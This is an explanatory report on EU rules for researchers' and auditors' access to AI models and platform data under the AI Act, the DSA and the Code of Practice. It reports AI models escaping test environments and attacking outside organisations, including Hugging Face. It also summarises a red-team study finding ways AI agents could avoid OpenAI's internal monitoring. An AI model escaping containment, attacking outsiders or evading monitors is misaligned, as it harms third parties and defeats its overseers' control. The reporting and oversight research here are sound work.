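National market surveillance authorities, which check that products sold in the EU are legal, will supervise most high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers to give these authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data they need for their work. The authorities can demand source code only if tests and documents have proved insufficient and the code is needed to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

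Bodies that protect fundamental rights can see documentation under Article 77. For example, an equality body might suspect that a hiring tool rejects older applicants. Under the original Act, it could have requested the documents from the company. It must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain any documents it lacks from the company without undue delay. If the documents do not settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the tool. The equality body might hire a university statistician to analyse the results, who would have to keep confidential information secret.

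For now, these powers are weak because companies do not yet have to produce most of the documents. The rules requiring them apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date could apply to a symptom checker sold as a medical device. A general chatbot probably does not become high-risk just because people ask it about drug doses.

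The AI Office directly supervises most chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, and those that form part of a very large platform or search engine. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, appoint outside experts and auditors, and order the company to provide access and explanations. But it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not pass a chatbot's records to a vetted researcher under the DSA.

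### What can the scientific panel do?

The Act gives independent scientists a formal role through the scientific panel set up under Article 68. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts, mostly academics, for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk. *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, on the legal database Springlex, requires at least a simple majority of the members to agree, which is currently 31 people. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but does not have to.

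The panel cannot demand anything from a company directly. It can ask the European Commission to require documents or information from a provider, as Recital 163 in the Act's preamble describes. Article 91 requires the panel to substantiate its request, so it may need some evidence before it can ask for more. Researchers outside the panel can help by publishing tests of models that are already available, since the panel's alerts to the Commission may include information from any source it considers relevant.

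### How deeply can the Commission examine a model?

For general-purpose AI models, the Commission usually starts by requesting documents and information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. Before requesting access, it can discuss internal tests and safeguards with the company.

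Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, the European Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the evaluation.

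The Commission can require the company to stop logging what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the company might read the test questions and work out which weakness the Commission suspected. By contrast, the operator of a secure environment under the DSA has to record researchers' access.

### How can an outside expert take part?

Suppose the AI Office wants to use a university computer scientist's test to check whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus. The Commission could select her through a public call for experts, which it may also use to compile a standing list for later evaluations. It could also appoint her directly if she sits on the scientific panel, or hire her through public procurement.

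The Commission must check that any outside expert it appoints to evaluate an AI model is independent of AI companies. It considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with one, whether she has had a contract with the company concerned or any other provider over at least the past 12 months, and any earlier evaluations she did for the Commission. She must declare her interests and commit to suitable security measures. The company can submit reasons why she is unsuitable, but the Commission decides.

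The check on contracts could make it harder to appoint the most experienced candidates, because few people have tested an advanced model before its release, and those who have generally needed an agreement with the developer. The regulation does not automatically disqualify people with such agreements, so the Commission could still appoint someone who had tested a rival's model without payment. If the Commission were much stricter, it might end up with independent experts who had never done this kind of work.

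#### What may the expert publish?

The expert can publish very little of what she learns during the evaluation. Under *Article 78* (Future of Life Institute), everyone involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The rule protects trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information, as well as investigations and public security. Appointed experts must also observe the professional secrecy that the EU treaties impose on officials, even after their work ends. They must delete data they no longer need for the evaluation.

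The computer scientist could publish the test she had designed before her appointment. She probably could not publish the model's score, quote the company's documents or keep the model's answers for an academic article. Once her appointment ended, she could run the same test on the public version of the model and publish those results, but she could not use anything she had learned during the appointment, such as a phrase that switches off a safety filter.

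Article 78 protects trade secrets except in the cases listed in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which include exercising freedom of expression and disclosing wrongdoing in the public interest. If the expert discovered that the company had hidden a serious danger, this exception might protect her from a trade secrets claim. But it does not clearly release her from professional secrecy, so she would be safer reporting the danger to the Commission and letting it decide what to make public.

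### What have companies promised in the Code of Practice?

Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and look for weaknesses, but not to let outsiders do so. The promise to involve outsiders comes from the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but the preamble to the July amendments stresses that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies.

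Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes the access these evaluators should get. This access can include the calculations inside the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

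A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and cannot find a qualified evaluator. It can then still release the model, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception considerably weakens the promise of outside evaluation, because a company could offer terms that few evaluators would accept and then report that it found none. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine.

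#### Testing after release

The Code also covers models already on the market, and these provisions come closest to giving researchers a right of access. Signatories commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of these models, and to publishing their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also commit not to train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

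The Code also protects good-faith research by barring signatories from suing these evaluators or closing their accounts over their tests or findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. For example, they must not misuse users' data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for reporting weaknesses, which may delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary.

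The medical team might not benefit much. The protection is for outside evaluators in the Code's sense, so a team that tests the chatbot from an ordinary account may not have it. The Code also concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company could reasonably tell the team that wrong drug doses, though a serious problem, belong to a different kind of research.

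#### Who signed?

The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet its duties under Article 55, but it can propose another way to do so, which need not involve outsiders. Researchers cannot enforce the Code against a signatory and can only tell the AI Office that a company is not keeping its promises.

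### How has the Commission used its powers so far?

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Its first known cases concern two incidents from that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

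On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

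In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and was still assessing their replies, so it had apparently not yet evaluated either company's models. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

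The companies' replies are not public. Researchers can request them under the EU's general rules on access to documents, but the Commission can refuse to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to respond. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can read most of the file, but an independent researcher who wants to publish a study of the evidence does not get this access.

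### Does the Act cover tests before a model's release?

The planned investigations may depend on two research exemptions in Article 2. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the first covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. This helps independent researchers because, for example, a university that retrains a model only to study its behaviour does not have to meet the duties of an AI provider.

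The dispute concerns the second exemption, which covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). Both summer incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to them (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

The exemption's broad wording favours the companies, because it covers "any" testing. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, such as trying out a hiring tool on real applicants. A closed test that an agent escapes from does not fit that description well, even if the agent does real damage.

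The Commission has two fairly good answers. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Mentioning development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

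The other answer depends on which models the companies were testing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI treat versions that a provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. If a company was testing a new version of a model it already sold, the Commission could argue that the duties already applied. That argument would not work for a model from a new training run. The companies could also reply that Article 55 requires them to consider a model's development only once they put the model on the market. The EU's courts may have to decide.

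If the companies are right, the AI Office may be unable to demand records of dangerous tests until the company releases the model. If the company never releases it, the Office might never be able to demand them. The public would then depend on the company's own account of what went wrong.

### Should the EU add a right for researchers?

A right of access like the one in the DSA would add people and ideas that the AI Office lacks. The July amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but leave the amount to be decided in the budget. Even a well-funded regulator mainly needs to know whether a company has broken the law, while a researcher may want to know why a model behaves as it does. Published research also lets other scientists find mistakes, which is very difficult when an evaluation is confidential.

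Such a right would also make researchers less dependent on the companies they study. Under the Code, an evaluator who hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. The company can also favour evaluators who ask convenient questions, since no rule forbids it. If a regulator approved the researchers, as under the DSA, they would not lose access for publishing a critical report.

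The strongest objection to giving researchers access is that a model's weights could be stolen. Someone who stole the weights of an advanced model could run it without its safety measures, and nobody could reliably get every copy back. This is a good reason not to send weights to dozens of university teams, but a much weaker reason to stop them from running experiments on the company's own servers or reading its safety test results in a secure environment.

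Vetted access under the DSA has started slowly, which raises a more practical doubt about creating a right of access under the AI Act. Such a right would need similar vetting, and few people can judge both the science and the security of research projects. If the AI Office did the vetting without more staff, it would have less time to examine models itself.

If researchers could obtain internal test reports, companies might also write less down, and their lawyers might advise engineers to test less or to describe bad results vaguely. The Act limits this risk by requiring some tests and documentation, but a report can meet the requirements and still be unhelpful. The EU accepted the same risk for platforms' experiments in the DSA.

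A narrow right of access seems easier to defend than a full copy of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It could give approved researchers free access to released models on the company's servers, protect them from losing their accounts and let them read the results of the safety tests that the AI Act already requires. The Commission's experts would remain the only outsiders with a right to examine the weights. Signatories to the Code already offer some of this to evaluators they select, so the main change for them would be that a regulator would choose the evaluators.

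## What can outside auditors of AI systems examine in practice?

Outside auditors can already apply for data about AI features inside the largest platforms and search engines, such as the AI-written summaries in Google Search. From January 2027, they can also apply for data about ChatGPT. But no researcher appears to have received internal data about an AI feature under the DSA yet. No EU law lets independent researchers test a model before its release, so they need the company's agreement, which Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given to a few evaluators.

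### What ChatGPT's designation changes

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, on 31 August 2026. All three must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

A chatbot counts as a search engine partly because the DSA has no category for very large AI services, as Bruns notes. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT meets that definition now that it has access to the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI and the Commission had treated it as an ordinary search engine under the DSA since 2024. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for a very large service.

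#### Is ordinary chat a "related system"?

It is still unclear whether the new duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine base their case for including them on the words "related systems" in Article 34, which sets out the risks that OpenAI must assess.

One argument for this reading is that a single conversation can include answers with and without a web search. Suppose a patient sends ten messages about a new medicine, and ChatGPT searches the web to answer two of them. An auditor who saw only those two answers could not tell whether a wrong dose came from a web page or from a chatbot error earlier in the conversation.

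OpenAI could reply that "related systems" are only those that support the search, such as systems that rank sources. It could also point to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking but not its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat to show that ChatGPT's designation follows earlier practice, but the example also shows that a designation can exclude part of an app.

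They argue that even if ordinary chat is not covered, OpenAI must still assess how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, which the model's design and training data affect. On that view, auditors could ask how OpenAI built the model but could not see most of the conversations people have with it. That access would help a study of news sources more than it would help the medical team from the earlier sections.

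The Irish regulator may face the question of whether ordinary chat is in scope before the Commission answers it, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland and researchers' requests would end up there. OpenAI would probably have to go to court to argue that ordinary chat is out of scope, since the amendment procedure does not cover that objection.

#### What can researchers get without vetting?

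Article 40(12) may not give researchers much data from ChatGPT, because most conversations are not public. Conversations that users have shared through a public link are the most likely to be covered.

OpenAI has started to offer advertising in ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe, and it must also publish an archive of the advertisements. An auditor could use the archive to see who advertises health products and which groups they target, but not which conversations the advertisements appeared in.

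### Did AlgorithmWatch get Google's data?

Google Search, X and LinkedIn have had the extra duties since 2023, so auditors who want to study AI in these services do not have to wait until 2027. The duties also cover features that the companies added later.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies the social effects of algorithms, made the best-known request for data about such a feature. The request concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. AlgorithmWatch fears that people who read a summary will not visit the newspapers and specialist websites it draws on, and that these will lose the income they need to produce reliable information.

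AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes tests from September 2025. Google had said it would not show Overviews for news or political topics, but the testers easily got Overviews about the German government. Several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, months after he had left office. In later tests, Overviews on politics appeared less often. AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was reacting to a complaint that media and digital organisations had filed with the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Brooker (2025) reports in *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* that the complaint accused Google of violating the DSA.

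Tests like these can show that a summary is wrong, but not what readers did after seeing it. In the last week of October 2025, when the new procedure opened, AlgorithmWatch therefore sent the Bundesnetzagentur a request for Google's internal data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the Overview. Oliver Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, said in a press release that companies kept asking researchers to trust their data on risk, and that researchers might now see those data themselves.

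This was AlgorithmWatch's second attempt. Its first, on 17 February 2024, was a request for data about chatbots ahead of that year's European Parliament elections. The right was originally due to take effect that day, but the detailed rules took another 20 months.

#### What happened to the request?

On 4 September 2026 Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was "already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" to investigate Google. This is probably a mistake, because the press release they link to announces a request and doesn't mention an approval. Twelve days later Weller said in her talk that regulators had not approved any requests. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, which the law firm Matheson wrote after the Irish regulator published its guidance in February, also says that this regulator had not yet used its power to request data. The Irish regulator makes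 the final decision on requests to Google.

According to the *Activity report 2025* (2026) of Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, it received eight applications for data access in 2025, the first within 24 hours of the rules taking effect. Applicants withdrew six because they preferred the easier route for public data. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also tells researchers to consider that route first. Another applicant withdrew an application and submitted a revised version, which the Bundesnetzagentur forwarded to the regulator in the platform's country on 29 December 2025.

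The report does not name the applicants. AlgorithmWatch may well have made the forwarded request, because public data cannot show what people do after a search. If so, the normal deadline of 80 working days had passed by late April 2026, even if counted from the day the request was forwarded. The Irish regulator may have extended the deadline or refused the request, or AlgorithmWatch may have withdrawn it.

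#### What regulators know about AI Overviews

Regulators already have some of the information that AlgorithmWatch lacks. MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* reports that Google gave the Commission a special risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU. In April 2026 Italy's coordinator, AGCOM, asked the Commission to examine AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, after a complaint from newspaper publishers. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) sets out the legal basis, and Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026) covers the request in English.

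An auditor could use the EU's general rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for Google's risk assessment. When a journalist requested X's risk assessment under the same rules, the Commission refused because it presumed that such reports were confidential. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, faulted the Commission for refusing without examining the report. Her decisions are not binding, but this one would support a request for Google's assessment.

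### What do the auditors hired by platforms see?

The firm that audits a company each year under Article 37 of the DSA can examine much more than a vetted researcher can. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give it access to company data and premises, and no regulator has to approve each dataset first.

The main drawback is that the company chooses and pays the auditing firm. The DSA therefore bans fees that depend on the result. The firm must not have sold the company other services on the same subjects in the 12 months before the audit, and it may not do so in the 12 months afterwards. But it can audit the same company for ten years in a row, so a new auditor could lose up to nine more contracts if it is strict.

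The audit firm also answers a different question from a researcher's. For ChatGPT, it would check whether OpenAI had properly assessed the danger of bad medical advice and taken reasonable measures against it. It might read some conversations, but it would not have to estimate how many patients received a dangerous answer, and it could not give the conversations to a university.

The firm's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is either of the last two, the firm must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it will not. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential information. The first very large services took on their duties in August 2023 and published their first audits in November 2024. On that timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would appear in about April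 2028.

#### The 2026 reports

The companies published most of this year's audits and risk assessments in late November. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) identifies one clear case of an auditor contradicting its client. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

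FTI evidently kept the contract after giving the site its first bad rating, which is some evidence that a paid auditor can be independent. The site received the same rating for the same failure a year later, which shows how little an audit can do by itself.

Most of the new material about AI comes from the risk assessments, which the companies write themselves. Google added the risks of people using AI when thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly described them as made elsewhere. At the time, X was under investigation over such images from its own chatbot, Grok. An outsider who relied on X's assessment would get a rather misleading idea of where the images were made.

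TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If there were 80 million, TikTok would have found nearly all of them, but if there were 300 million, it would have missed about three quarters. A vetted researcher could settle this by requesting a random sample of videos and checking how many of the AI-generated ones had no label.

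Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has put the reports into a free searchable library. Auditors can use it to find out what a company has already admitted, but the search matches exact words, so it can miss relevant passages. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports do not establish whether a service is safe.

### Five questions an auditor might ask

| Question | Data needed | Legal route for researchers | Main obstacle |
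|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI summaries take readers away from news sites? | Clicks after searches with and without a summary | DSA, Article 40(4) | No approved requests so far |
| How often does a chatbot give patients harmful advice? | A random sample of conversations | DSA, Article 40(4), for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Doubts about ordinary chat; health data |
| What is in a model's training data? | The data, or an index of them | Public summary under the AI Act; possibly the DSA | Trade secrets |
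| Does an unreleased model have dangerous capabilities? | Access to the model, including a version without safeguards | None | The company decides |
| Is a hiring tool biased? | Applications, scores and applicants' characteristics | DSA if a very large platform runs it; otherwise applicants' GDPR requests | Incomplete data |

#### Lost news traffic

AlgorithmWatch's question is the easiest of the five to answer with the DSA, because it requires only totals and no personal data. But the figures AlgorithmWatch asked for might not be enough to show that Overviews caused the loss.

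Suppose people click on a website after 40% of searches without an AI Overview and 25% of searches with one. Overviews may not cause the whole difference, because Google may show them mainly for simple questions, such as the date of an election, after which fewer people would have clicked anyway. Google could isolate the effect of Overviews by switching them off for a random group of users. Researchers may request the results of such experiments, so AlgorithmWatch should ask whether Google ran one. If Google did not, AlgorithmWatch could compare clicks just before and after Overviews launched in each country, but this is weaker evidence because other things may have changed too.

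Rival search engines may see Google's click data before researchers do. On 16 July 2026 the Commission decided how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including chatbots that offer search, under the Digital Markets Act, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals will get daily records for five years at cost-based prices, with locations down to small regions.

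The right to Google's search history data under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) exists to promote competition, so researchers cannot use it. Google has also appealed the requirement to share the data. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's complaint that it must share people's search history "without sufficient anonymization".

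#### Harmful advice in chat logs

The medical team would need a large random sample of conversations if dangerous answers are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 answers about drug doses is dangerous. In a random sample of 3,000 such answers, the team would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but it could not say much about how common they are. In a sample of 30,000, it would expect to find about 30, which is enough for a rough estimate. At two minutes per answer, a doctor would need 1,000 hours to read all 30,000.

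Sample size also matters legally, because applicants must explain why a smaller request would not be enough. A regulator may hesitate to release 30,000 conversations about people's health, and this calculation is probably the team's best justification for requesting that many. The team could also start with a small sample and apply for more if it finds something, but a second application would take months.

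If the regulator or a court decided that ordinary chat was outside the DSA, the team could study only answers for which ChatGPT had searched the web. Those answers might be more accurate than the rest, so their error rate could make the chatbot look safer than it is. If a chatbot were not part of a very large service, the team would have to rely on conversations that users donate.

#### The content of training data

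Auditors may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a private patients' forum or on the test questions that it later used to advertise the model's abilities. The summaries that the AI Act requires can show that the developer scraped a large website, but they do not list individual pages.

Vetted researchers might be able to obtain more data about ChatGPT if Vermeulen and Lemoine are right that the risk assessment must consider training data where they affect search results. A team studying media pluralism could ask OpenAI how many articles from each of 500 European newspapers were in the training data. This request would be easier to justify than one for the articles themselves, because the counts would reveal less. OpenAI could still object that the counts would reveal how it selects its data, or that no such counts exist.

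Auditors can also test whether a particular text was in a model's training data without having access to that data. If a chatbot that is not searching the web completes a long, obscure paragraph word for word, the text was very probably in its training data. If it fails, the auditor learns little, because models do not memorise most of what they are trained on.

#### Dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model

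An auditor testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon needs access to the model itself, and preferably also to a version that does not refuse dangerous questions. The DSA does not provide access to a model that is not yet part of any service. Only the Commission can demand access under the AI Act, and companies may argue that the Act does not apply before a model is released.

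The answer to this question is also much less useful if it comes late. An auditor who waits for the release can test the public version, but by then other people can use it too. A developer that publishes the weights cannot withdraw them if the auditor finds something alarming.

#### Bias in a hiring tool

An auditor's route to data about a hiring tool depends on who runs the tool. Peers includes LinkedIn among the companies with designated services, and discrimination is one of the risks that the DSA covers. A vetted researcher could therefore ask for data on how LinkedIn ranks candidates or shows job advertisements to men and women. LinkedIn might argue that a separate tool that recruiters pay for is not part of the designated platform, much as OpenAI might argue about ordinary chat.

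Most hiring tools come from smaller companies that the DSA's special rules do not cover. The AI Act will require documentation for these tools, but it will go to regulators rather than researchers.

For now, researchers can ask rejected applicants to request their own data. Applicants should ask quickly, because the employer may want to delete their applications soon after filling the job. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) describes a decision of 21 January 2026 in which the Administrative Court of Düsseldorf held that an organisation may not erase personal data while it still has to answer a request for them. The researchers would still mostly hear from people who suspect discrimination, and employers often do not record characteristics such as ethnicity.

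An experiment may work better. An employer that has bought the tool could let researchers submit 500 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one candidate has a German-sounding name and the other a Turkish-sounding one. If the tool favoured the German-sounding name in 320 pairs and the Turkish-sounding name in 180, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers would need the employer's consent, but might not need the developer's unless its contract with the employer forbids such tests. The experiment would show how names affect the tool's choices, but not how many real people lost a job because of them.

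### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

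| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Vetted researchers under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsiders? | Anthropic | OpenAI | A regulator, from those who apply |
| What can they examine? | Much of what employees can see | What each agreement covers | The data in the reasoned request |
| Can the company redact their reports? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, to protect confidential information | Not under the DSA itself |
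| Can it hold up publication? | It cannot veto a report | It can request a delay | Not under the DSA itself |

METR's staff at Anthropic appear to have the broadest access. An agreed scope, as at OpenAI, can still allow thorough work, but it makes excluding an awkward subject easier for a company. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI benefits from using four organisations, because they can bring different methods and perhaps notice each other's mistakes.

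#### How much do the redactions hide?

Even narrow redactions can remove much of a report's most useful evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, drew on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

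That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might have contributed to the acceleration METR was studying. But readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check it. METR did tell them what kind of evidence was missing and why, which is better than leaving it out silently. It also said that month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so having access did not stop METR from publicly criticising the company.

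#### Did the access change anything?

OpenAI had let outsiders examine its systems before the November agreements. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and METR published their findings in October 2026 as *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since said it monitors all such training for its most capable models.

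No vetted researcher could have found this, because the monitoring covered OpenAI's internal work, not a service used by the public. The results also came out within months, while researchers who applied under the DSA a year earlier do not seem to have received any data.

#### Are voluntary agreements better than a legal right?

Independent evaluators have no legal right to examine unreleased models or a company's internal work, so they can do so only through voluntary agreements. Both companies deserve some credit for allowing reports that embarrassed them. But Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to resident bank examiners goes too far. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot send them away because it dislikes their conclusions. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

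METR also has reason to be cautious: it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and losing either would make it much less useful as an evaluator. The published reports show no sign that it has held back, though outsiders would find that hard to detect. More evaluators would reduce the risk, but few organisations have the skills, and the companies decide which of them to admit.

For data about the public, a legal right is clearly better in principle than access that a company chooses to give. Neither announcement would help AlgorithmWatch, whose question is about Google, and OpenAI did not choose the medical team as one of its evaluators. OpenAI could give the team a sample of conversations now if the GDPR allowed it, but it has little reason to help outsiders count its dangerous answers. From January 2027, the team can apply to a regulator instead, and the regulator will not be able to refuse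 because OpenAI is reluctant.
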